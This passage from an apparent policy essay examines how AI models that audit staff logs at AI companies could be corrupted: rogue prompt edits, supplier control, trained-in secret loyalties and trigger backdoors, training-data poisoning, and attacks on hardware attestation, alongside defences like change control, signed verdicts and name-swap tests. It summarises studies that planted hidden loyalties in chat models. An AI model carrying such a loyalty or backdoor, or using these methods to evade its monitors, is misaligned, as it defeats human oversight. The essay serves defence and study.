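With Diella in that role, bidders would have a reason to bribe someone to change its instructions. A bidder who can get an official to write favourable criteria could instead ask for a sentence in Diella's instructions saying that an odd technical requirement is normal for this kind of contract. Officials who relied on Diella's assessment might then approve the tender in good faith. If AKSHI kept running both Diella and its own large tenders, it would control the system that checks its purchases. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. It would be useful to know which body can edit Diella's instructions and whether that body also buys through the tenders Diella checks.

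### The supplier as a controller

Many companies would rent an auditing model instead of building one. The supplier can then replace the model, add a filter in front of it, or withdraw the version its customers have tested. It may do so for good reasons, such as fixing a fault, and its customers may notice only that the scores have shifted. A dishonest employee of the supplier could make the same changes for someone at a customer company.

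If a frontier AI company audits its staff with its own model, the people under review include those who trained the model and can update it. If it rents a competitor's model instead, the competitor may get to read records of the company's most sensitive work.

Courts in the United States have recently considered a supplier's power over its models in a dispute about military use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's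 ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the September ruling stood.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court's reasoning concerns what a supplier is able to do, while the California court's concerns why the government acted. A supplier's influence over a model can be a real risk, and a customer can also use that risk as a pretext to punish a supplier it dislikes. An executive who wanted to get rid of an effective outside auditor could sound responsible by making the same security argument.

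A customer can reduce its supplier's power by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier then can't change the auditor overnight, but the customer's administrators can. The customer also has to test and install each improvement itself, and may spend months with an auditor worse than the newest version. A contract that promises 30 days' notice of any change is cheaper, but the customer has to trust the supplier to keep it.

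### Change control for an auditor

Change control is the set of steps a proposed change must go through before it reaches a live system. Most software companies already have some version of it, mainly to catch mistakes. For an auditing model, it also has to stop deliberately harmful changes, so it needs to cover all five layers in the table, and ideally the alert threshold as well.

Two people who answer to different managers should approve each change, for example one from the security department and one from internal audit. If both worked for the head of security, the head of security could tell both to approve it. They need to see the exact words or code that will change, because a summary such as "clarify emergency access policy" would describe the executive's sentence quite accurately without revealing its effect. If there are 20 changes a week and each approver spends half an hour on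 each, the approvals take 20 hours of skilled work. The approver from outside the security department may also not understand the changes, and people who approve things all day start to rush.

Delaying changes to the auditor by, for example, three days stops anyone from loosening it on the night of a theft and gives the approvers' colleagues time to object. But the delay also leaves known faults in place. If staff discover a phrase that makes the model ignore a session, insiders who know of it have three days to use it. A company could delay only the changes that make the auditor more lenient and apply stricter ones at once.

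Which kind a change is isn't always obvious. An instruction to be stricter about one team's logins might produce 500 false alarms that hide a real one. Rescoring last month's records with each change would help to sort them. Any change that substantially lowers a score would have to wait. But if no executive used emergency access last month, the sentence about executives would not change any scores, and the software would let it through. The rescored records should therefore include staged examples of rare and dangerous acts.

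Notifying an outside party, such as an audit firm or a regulator, makes it harder to hide a change that everyone inside has agreed to, including one that the chief executive has ordered. If the company sends only a fingerprint of the new instructions, the outsider learns that something has changed but not what. The full text is far more useful, but it also shows what the auditor ignores, so a leak would help employees who wanted to steal. For this reason, xAI's remedy of publishing its prompts suits a public chatbot much better than an auditor. As with alerts, the company could send a fingerprint every time and give the outsider the right to read the text, in this case on the company's premises. Reading it takes the outsider's time, and the notice does little good if the outsider never reads the text.

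Emergencies need a faster route. If an update makes the auditor flag every login in the company, somebody has to be able to fix it that night without waiting for two approvers. One engineer could make the change alone, with immediate notice to the approvers and the outside party, and the software would restore the old version after 24 hours unless both approvers had confirmed the new one. Since a theft could take only an hour, the company should rescore everything from the emergency period under the normal instructions once they are restored. This won't prevent a theft, but it can reveal one by the next day, though it means processing a day's records twice. A second emergency change in the same month might need a board member's consent, so that an engineer can't keep renewing the change every evening.

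Together, these measures would make it much riskier for the executive to add the sentence. The executive would need two approvers from different departments to accept the wording, and would have to wait three days, during which an outside firm could ask to read it. If an engineer used the emergency route on the executive's behalf, Monday's rescoring would raise the alert that Sunday's instructions had prevented. The executive could still succeed if both approvers thought the sentence was sensible and the outside firm didn't ask to read it.

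### Who runs the approval software

All of these steps are settings or records in a computer system. The approval by two people is a database entry, the three-day delay is a number in a configuration file, and the outside firm's address is in a list. If the administrators under audit also run that system, they can make a change look properly approved by creating an account for a second approver who doesn't exist, setting the delay to zero for ten minutes, or sending the notice to an address that nobody reads.

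Administrators may not need to forge anything to change the auditor. An approval process binds people only if the live system refuses changes that have not gone through it. If an engineer can edit the live prompt directly, the process relies on the engineer choosing to follow it. In May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt even though xAI had a review process.

A company can make the refusal automatic with digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The machine running the auditor would accept new instructions only if two approvers had signed them, each with a key kept on a separate physical device. An administrator could then no longer fake an approval by editing a database. But the administrator of that machine could still remove the signature check or replace the list of accepted keys, and then load any instructions.

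It is therefore important that the people who run the approval system, those who run the auditor's machines and those under review are separate groups with different managers. A large company can do this, though it has to duplicate some scarce staff. A security team of five probably can't, and would have to pay an outside firm to run the approvals, which would give that firm some control over the auditor too. Someone outside also needs technical proof of what the machine is running, to check that the instructions in use are the approved ones.

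Approvers can check a new model version much less thoroughly than a new sentence in the auditor's instructions. The request they see may be a single line that replaces version 6 with version 7. They can read the supplier's notes and compare the two versions' scores on old records, but they can't read the change itself, which consists of billions of numbers.

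## Loyalties trained into the auditing model

The people who train an auditing model can teach it to overlook one person while auditing everyone else normally. They can do this without adding a sentence to its instructions or a name to an exempt list, so inspecting the instructions or the list would reveal nothing wrong.

An auditing model learns largely from log records labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose a company trains its auditor on 200,000 of these records, and an engineer slips in 100 that show the chief operating officer copying model weights and are labelled harmless. Training adjusts the auditor's parameters until its answers match the labels, including the false ones. The engineer can then delete the 100 records, but the auditor may still give the executive's next theft a low harm score, and nobody can easily find the part of the model that causes it.

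### General weakening, backdoors and secret loyalties

The crudest approach is to make the auditor worse at everything it does. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect, because ordinary performance tests reveal it. If a company stages 500 thefts, an auditor that normally flags 80 per cent should flag about 400, and chance will rarely move the count by more than 20. An auditor weakened to 70 per cent would flag only about 350. A thief who weakened the auditor this way would also gain little, because the auditor would still have a 70 per cent chance of flagging the real theft.

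A backdoor is behaviour that somebody trains or writes into a model and that appears only under a hidden condition, called the trigger. For a log auditor, the trigger might be an odd file name or a made-up ticket number. The auditor still flags about 400 of the 500 staged thefts, because none contains the trigger. Testers can't realistically guess the trigger. If it is a string of 20 lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities.

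A secret loyalty serves a person or group, which researchers call its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives an executive at an AI company as one example. Some loyalties need a password to switch them on. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* focuses on models that always pursue the principal's interests and decide for themselves how to do so. Such a model has no fixed trigger for investigators to find.

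In 2026 some researchers argued that a hidden trigger is the most likely way to corrupt a monitoring model. Weakening the monitor broadly shows up in tests. Training it to ignore anything that mentions its principal is too narrow, because stealing data or disabling a safeguard looks much the same whoever benefits. A loyal monitor would therefore have to infer from context which harmful acts served its principal, or receive a secret signal, which is effectively a trigger.

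The argument is about monitors of AI models, and it is weaker for an auditor of human staff. Staff logs contain account names, so an auditor could recognise and favour an executive who used their own account, with no need for a secret password. The executive would need a trigger if an accomplice did the copying. A trigger is also safer for the executive, since testers can guess an executive's name much more easily than a random string. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this case, on filters that screen requests to chatbots. It concludes that an insider with access to a filter's training data could probably plant a trigger without testers noticing any loss of quality.

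### Chat models loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in chat models and measured how well auditors could find it. They used three models from the openly available Qwen-2.5 family, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, when the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. In all other conversations, the model was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

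The 60,237 synthetic training conversations included near misses, in which the user lacked such views or held them about a different politician, and the assistant refused to help. Lamerton and Roger tested each model on 200 new conversations where the loyalty should have appeared. It appeared in 70.0 per cent for the smallest model, 69.5 per cent for the middle one and 70.0 per cent for the largest. It also appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per cent of conversations about another politician. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the near misses, these error rates rose to 22 and 19 per cent respectively.

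The auditors used black-box methods, which examine a model's answers but not its weights. Five of these were static, meaning they used prompts written in advance. The auditors asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer or private notes for it to continue, gave it text to continue without the usual chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers for each model at each level of knowledge.

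Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, and still detected nothing when they also knew which kind of user triggered the loyalty. These two conditions covered 1,350 answers across the three models. When auditors knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate was 17 per cent, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. They still detected nothing with eight of the 15 combinations of model and method.

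Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and further models score the results. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level of knowledge. Even when Petri was given the politician's name, the loyal models' scores were hard to distinguish from those of untrained models. When it was given both the name and the condition that triggered the loyalty, a manual check found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of the audits. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of a trained loyalty. Lamerton and Roger also consider it unrealistic for an auditor to know this much.

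Comparing results across names worked better. When the best-informed Petri audit of the 7-billion-parameter model was repeated with four other politicians, the one the model was loyal to stood out from them on three of the four scores. This suggests that auditors can confirm a suspicion about a particular person if they already have a good idea of what triggers the loyalty.

Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, each time mixing the poisoned conversations with a larger share of ordinary ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

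| Share of poison in the data | Loyalty appeared when expected | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Poisoned among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 12 or 13 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 6 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 of 3 |

Dilution did not clearly weaken the loyalty, partly because the researchers added more ordinary data while keeping the amount of poison roughly constant. Static methods did even worse on these models, detecting the loyalty in at most 3.3 per cent of answers when auditors knew the politician's name. The screening figures come from very few conversations. The screener gave its top rating to perhaps a third to a half of the poison in each sample, but one flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

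### What carries over to a log auditor

Lamerton and Roger tested chat models, not a model that reads staff logs, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a corrupted auditor would excuse its principal or how often testers would notice. The models were also small by the standards of frontier companies. As in the study, though, training could probably plant a narrow disposition in an auditor while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and testers who don't know whom to ask about would probably miss it.

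A loyalty that works 70 per cent of the time would be a poor tool for a thief, because the auditor would behave normally the other 30 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, although early versions sometimes gave the reply without the phrase. This supports the view that a rogue controller would choose a trigger.

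A log auditor should be easier to test than a chatbot in one respect, because it produces a score. A company can change only the name on a record and see whether the score changes. Screening the auditor's training data would probably be harder than screening a chatbot's. A conversation that encourages violence stands out, but a poisoned log record might show an ordinary file copy labelled "harmless", which a reviewer could take for an honest labelling mistake. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may also use training data that looks entirely innocent.

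### Backdoors that are infeasible to detect

Some backdoors would escape even much better tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that is computationally infeasible to detect. Finding it would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a practical amount of time. Nobody has proved that the problem is that hard, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

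In one example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret method for changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan, and the company can sell this service to customers.

One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, for which only the trainer has the secret key. The trainer treats each input as a message, *m*, followed by a short code, *s*, and adds a signature check to the original model, *h*:

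- if *s* is a valid signature of *m*, the output is whatever the trainer wants
- otherwise, the output is *h*(*m*, *s*), the original model's answer

Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. The method works for any model. Staging more thefts would not expose it, but someone who examined the model's weights might notice the added check.

Another version of the backdoor stays hidden even from an investigator who has all the weights and the training data. It works only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer that start training with part of the network filled with random numbers. The trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that training followed the agreed method would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered where those numbers came from.

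Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended this to larger networks in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hiding backdoors in widely used types of image classifier. On one standard set of images the backdoor worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and across all their tests three detection programs did little better than guessing. The backdoors reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a company might notice if it had a version without the backdoor for comparison.

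Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for one class of deep networks, no test of the weights can reliably distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, however much computing power the tester has. The networks must meet several conditions, including a first layer that stays random throughout training. The trainer again changes only how that layer's random numbers are generated. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoors, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. An outsider without the key could manipulate the model at least as well as its owner.

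They describe the existing method for hiding such backdoors in language models as far from practical, so an auditing company with access to the weights has some hope of finding a backdoor in a language model that reads logs. A company that can only send records to the auditor and read its scores can't rule one out, because the signature method works for any model.

### Backdoors planted only through labels

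Someone who can only add false labels to the training data is much less able to hide a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proved that a defender who has the model's weights and enough labelled examples of the trigger can reconstruct a backdoor planted this way.

Let *V* be the secret rule that determines whether an input contains the trigger. The attacker labels examples according to *V*, and training produces a model that applies the rule to new inputs. The training program has therefore learned *V* from examples. A defender with the same number of representative examples can run the same program and learn it too. If the attacker's model misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, then

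share of inputs on which the defender's version is wrong ≤ the larger of *ε*₁ and *ε*₀.

The attacker could choose a rule too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, but then the attacker's own model could not learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attackers' models memorised many of their training examples, but neither side did better than chance on new lists.

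The result is less reassuring in practice, because a company may have no examples of the trigger. It might get some by investigating a theft that the auditor missed, but a single theft may provide only a few. In another experiment, Kaneko used a program to search a model for likely triggers. The program produced good enough examples when the trigger combined a few phrases, but usually failed when the trigger combined ten.

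Reconstructing a backdoor is also different from discovering that one exists. Lamerton and Roger used training examples to make a model loyal to a politician, and auditors who didn't know the politician's name still missed the loyalty.

Kaneko's proof doesn't cover attackers who can write directly to the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. A contractor who labels log records usually can't do either, but an engineer who runs the training may be able to do both, and an administrator of the storage system might be able to replace the finished weights file. The strongest ways to hide a loyalty are therefore available to the insiders the auditor is meant to check.

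An executive may be able to order either change. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names states and company leaders as its greatest concerns, and Forethought also named company leaders. The paper predicts that an attacker would use an AI system that can do research, because planting a sophisticated loyalty would probably be too difficult for one person. The attacker would still have to tell that system what to do, so the paper recommends monitoring the instructions that staff give to such systems.

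### A shared base model

A developer normally trains a large general-purpose model, called the base model, and then adapts copies of it to particular jobs. A company might adapt one copy to write software and another to audit its staff. If somebody poisons the base model with a backdoor, both copies may inherit it. A particular phrase could then cause the coding agent to copy protected files, and the same phrase in the logs could cause the auditor to treat the copying as harmless.

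The additional training might remove the backdoor, so it is uncertain how often this would work. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, and training against bad behaviour sometimes hid a backdoor without removing it. But developers train some monitoring models much more intensively to recognise harmful material, which may remove backdoors more effectively. Researchers could settle much of this by poisoning a base model, turning it into an auditor by the usual method and testing whether the trigger still worked.

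Until someone has done that, it seems unwise to build the auditor on the same base model as the systems it guards. A separate model is expensive to train, and renting one gives another company some control over the auditor. But an older or smaller model with a different origin may be good enough for much of the work.

### A different policy in training

Companies can also train an auditor from a written policy. Another model uses the policy to generate thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and the auditor learns from them. Managers may review a different version of the policy from the one the training software reads. An administrator could leave the reviewed version unchanged and add a sentence to the other saying that executives may copy weights in an emergency.

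A sentence added to a training document is harder to discover afterwards than the same sentence in a system prompt. Once training is over, the auditor no longer needs the document, and the administrator can restore the original file. Reviewers who compare the approved policy with the live instructions will find they match.

The company could have the approvers sign a fingerprint of the policy and make the training software reject any other version. It should do the same for the generated examples, since someone could change those without changing the policy. These checks protect the auditor only if the people who run the training software can't turn them off.

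### Examining the model and its training data

White-box methods use a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. Lamerton and Roger did not try them but thought they might succeed where black-box methods had failed, because earlier researchers had detected some backdoors with fairly simple measurements of internal activity.

Results since May 2026 give reasons for caution. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to have odd habits. It found that white-box methods were substantially less successful than earlier work had suggested, and that their success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. *Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing* (Duddu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that models built to hide their abilities could withstand both black-box and white-box audits, though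 it did not study loyalties.

One new black-box method looks more promising. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes training a second model, the student, on a suspect model's answers and then questioning the student. After three answers, an automated investigator at least partly identified the suspect's hidden habit in 78 per cent of attempts when it questioned students, compared with 38 per cent when it questioned the suspects. The advantage shrank with more answers, and after 50 the investigator identified the exact habit more often by questioning the suspects.

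The method can also produce false accusations. When the instructions forbade an ordinary model, which hadn't been trained to have a hidden goal, from denying that it had one, the investigator correctly concluded in only 8 per cent of attempts that it had none. With two other sets of instructions, this rose to about half. The method would also need adapting for an auditor that produces only scores and can't describe its goals.

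Screening the training data may be more practical, but a small random sample is not enough. If 100 of 200,000 records are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 100 poisoned records in 2 million, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. The larger set would not necessarily weaken the backdoor, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

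A company could instead have a separate model relabel every record and send the disagreements to human reviewers. If the model disagreed with 1 per cent of the honest labels and all of the poisoned ones, the reviewers would read about 2,100 records. At a minute each, this would take 35 hours, which is reasonable for a system that guards model weights. The second model should not have learned from the same labels, or it might repeat the false ones.

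### Tests aimed at named people

If an AI that audits staff is secretly loyal to someone, there are fairly few likely candidates. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 principals across the leading AI companies and relevant governments deserve high priority. Including all the technical insiders with access to training would raise the total to between 500 and 2,000.

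Testing a chat model against a list of this size can be expensive because the tester also has to guess what triggers the loyalty. With 2,000 names, 100 possible conditions and 20 audits for each combination, a company would need 4 million audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless auditors can first narrow the possibilities.

A log auditor takes much less work to test. The company could write 50 staged thefts and insert each of the 2,000 names into every one, making 100,000 records. An auditor that reads ten million events a day could process them in 1 per cent of a day. If 1,999 people score about 0.9 for the same theft and one scores 0.1, the company has a good reason to investigate. The names need realistic roles and account histories, because the auditor might otherwise treat the records differently from genuine ones.

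This would be a strong test for a simple loyalty to one person, but it would miss a backdoor triggered only by the person's name together with a secret phrase. It could also miss an auditor that protected an executive's accomplices. The list has to include the chief executive and the auditor's own engineers, and an employee who reports to one of them may be reluctant to add that person.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

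Because some backdoors are hard to detect, Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both recommend looking for ways to disable them without finding them first. Goldwasser et al. analysed a method that makes small random changes to an input and averages the model's answers. This can disable a backdoor that depends on a tiny change to the input, but a trainer who knows how large the random changes will be can design a backdoor that still works despite them.

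Before a model audits logs, software could replace names with codes and rewrite tickets in standard wording. The model could not then favour an executive by name, and many secret trigger phrases would disappear. A trigger based on the order of events could survive. The auditor also needs to know people's roles to judge their actions, and a role such as chief operating officer may identify a single person. Whoever maintains the rewriting software could remove evidence, so the original records should remain available to reviewers.

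Further training is less dependable. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoors inconsistently. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under the usual method of further training.

An outside party could also supply the random numbers for training, so that the trainer couldn't choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest combining this with a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed method. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training. The protection would also be much weaker if the trainer chose the method and the data, as a company's own staff normally would.

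### Auditors with separate origins

A company could have auditors from different developers read the same logs. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this works well against secret loyalties because one principal is unlikely to have corrupted every developer's models. If one auditor excuses an executive's copying and two others flag it, the disagreement is a warning. The argument fails if one attacker gets into all the developers, or if one developer gets so far ahead that no other model can check its work, which the essay considers more likely than not.

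The auditors also have to stay separate after they arrive. If the company trains all of them on its own labelled records, the engineer who adds 100 false labels could corrupt every one. Each auditor should therefore have a different team to prepare its training data and hold its weights, even though this duplicates expensive work. Somebody also has to investigate when the auditors disagree. If a manager just accepts the lowest score, a low score from one corrupted auditor would be enough to excuse the theft.

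## Proving which auditor ran

Suppose an outside firm has tested a company's auditing model, read its instructions and approved both. On Sunday night an administrator swaps in an altered copy for an hour, steals the model weights and puts the approved version back. The firm's approval was sound, but it didn't cover the altered copy that reviewed the theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks simply because AI systems change so often. The firm therefore needs a way to check every morning which auditor reviewed the previous day's logs.

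### From a fingerprint to a signed verdict

The check has five steps.

1. The company fingerprints the auditor. It computes a fingerprint of the weights, the system prompt, the settings and the surrounding code, and then one of all four together:

   *F* = H(H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(code))

Adding one sentence to the prompt changes *F*. If the settings are short, anyone could fingerprint every alert threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matches, so the company should add a long random number to the settings before fingerprinting them.

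2. The company publishes *F*, for example in an append-only log that outsiders hold copies of. The firm that approved the auditor computes *F* itself from the files it read.

3. The hardware attests to what it loaded. Attestation is a signed report from a computer's hardware on the software it is running. As the machine starts, the processor fingerprints the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The processor also encrypts the program's memory, so that the administrators of the machine cannot read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this extends to AI chips. Intel's processor reports on the protected program, Nvidia's chip reports on itself, and Nvidia's chip releases its session keys only after both reports check out.

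4. The auditor signs each verdict. The approved program creates a secret key inside the protected memory, and the hardware includes the matching public key in its report. The program then signs each score together with *F*, a fingerprint of the records it read, and a running number:

   signed verdict = Sign(*F*, H(records), score, number)

5. The outside firm compares. It checks the chip maker's signature, compares *F* with the value it approved, checks the signature on each verdict and looks for gaps in the numbering. It also compares the fingerprints of the records with those in the log, which exposes any record that reached the log but not the auditor.

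The hardware's report covers only what the machine loads at launch. If the program fetches its prompt from a database an hour later, an administrator can change the prompt without affecting the report. The approved code therefore has to fingerprint every file it loads, even after launch, and refuse any that do not match.

The signatures on the verdicts matter because a genuine report can come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a client verify a legitimate server and then silently divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A company could likewise verify the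 approved auditor and then send its logs to another machine. A verdict signed inside the approved machine is better evidence, as long as nobody can extract the signing key.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a system like this, though for a different purpose. Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, such as summarising an email. In *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, Apple promises that nobody but the user can read a request, not even staff with administrative access to the servers.

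Apple puts the fingerprint of every software release in a public append-only log and promises to publish the software within 90 days so researchers can inspect it. Each server attests to the software it is running. The user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested fingerprints match a release in the log, so a server running unlisted software could not read it. The servers have no remote shell, the usual tool for running commands on a remote machine, and only certain predefined logs and measurements can leave them.

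In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component there that could leak user data has attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

For an auditor of staff, leaving out the remote shell is probably the most useful part to copy, because administrators would then have no ordinary way to change the auditor while it runs, though they would also find it harder to repair. It would also help to copy how Apple distributes requests among servers without knowing whose they are, which stops someone who has tampered with one server from steering a particular person's data to it. If a company assigned sessions at random to 50 auditing machines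 and an administrator had corrupted one, the administrator's own session would have only a 2 per cent chance of going there.

Apple deletes each request after answering it, whereas an auditor has to leave a lasting record. In Apple's system, the device that refuses to use an unapproved server also belongs to the user, and Apple's data-centre staff do not control it. A company's logs come from its own machines, where an administrator might be able to turn the refusal off, so somebody outside the company has to make the comparison.

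Apple's system also shows how much can depend on one company. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but could not confirm that the published source code produces the software Apple ships. Apple releases only part of the source, and its builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot compile the code and get an identical program.

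They also found that a check in the source code seems to be inactive on the servers. The code verifies the signature on an access token, but when the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, the servers still answered. An intruder would still need another valid token to get in, so the immediate danger was small. After the researchers reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged, according to Dittmar and colleagues. An inspector who approved an auditor by reading its source code could likewise believe that a check was active when it wasn't.

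### Administrators in the machine room

Attestation is reliable only if the hardware keeps its keys secret. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small device attached to a server's memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, that the attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, and that there was no evidence of its use outside the laboratory. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that needs physical access and control of the operating system.

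In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another cheap device, which can forge attestation reports on Intel's current server technology. This attack also requires control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it planned no fix because its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), also kept such attacks out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that removing the weakness behind the 2025 attacks would require changes to the processor itself, and that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because an attacker has to reach them first.

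That is some comfort to a company worried about strangers, but its server administrators can enter the building and may also control the operating system. The attackers the chip makers exclude are therefore almost exactly the people the auditor is meant to watch. An administrator who extracted the keys could run an altered auditor on another machine and give its verdicts valid signatures. The outside firm would then trust those verdicts more than if there had been no attestation.

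A company can make this harder by keeping the auditor's machines in another firm's building and requiring two people at every visit. Apple, which does design for physical attackers, takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case with a tamper switch. It checks the servers again on arrival, with an outside observer monitoring the process. Even with these measures, people still have to trust whoever can open the case.

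### Running a sample again

An outsider can avoid relying on the chip by running some of the same records through a separate copy of the approved auditor and comparing the answers. But the same model can give different answers to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).

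The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a computer that keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model does an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, which is to replay the answer with the calculations in a fixed order before releasing it.

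Karvonen and colleagues instead developed a test that tolerates rounding. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the test requires the company and the checker to use the same random numbers. Each possible token *i* gets a total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is the shared random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The model picks the token with the highest total. The checker runs the recorded answer through a trusted copy and calculates, for each position:

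divergence = *z*(token the checker would pick) − *z*(token on record)

The divergence is zero when the two tokens match, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs. Rounding errors usually produce small divergences, while a different model tends to produce larger ones. In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that someone had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes were sometimes hard to distinguish from rounding errors when the two sides used different chips.

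Re-running 1 per cent of an auditor's reviews would add about 1 per cent to its computing bill. This should expose an auditor that somebody has altered for good, but the administrator in the Sunday example needed it for only one session. If the altered auditor reviewed *k* sessions and the outsider re-runs a random share *s* of all sessions, then

chance of checking at least one altered review = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

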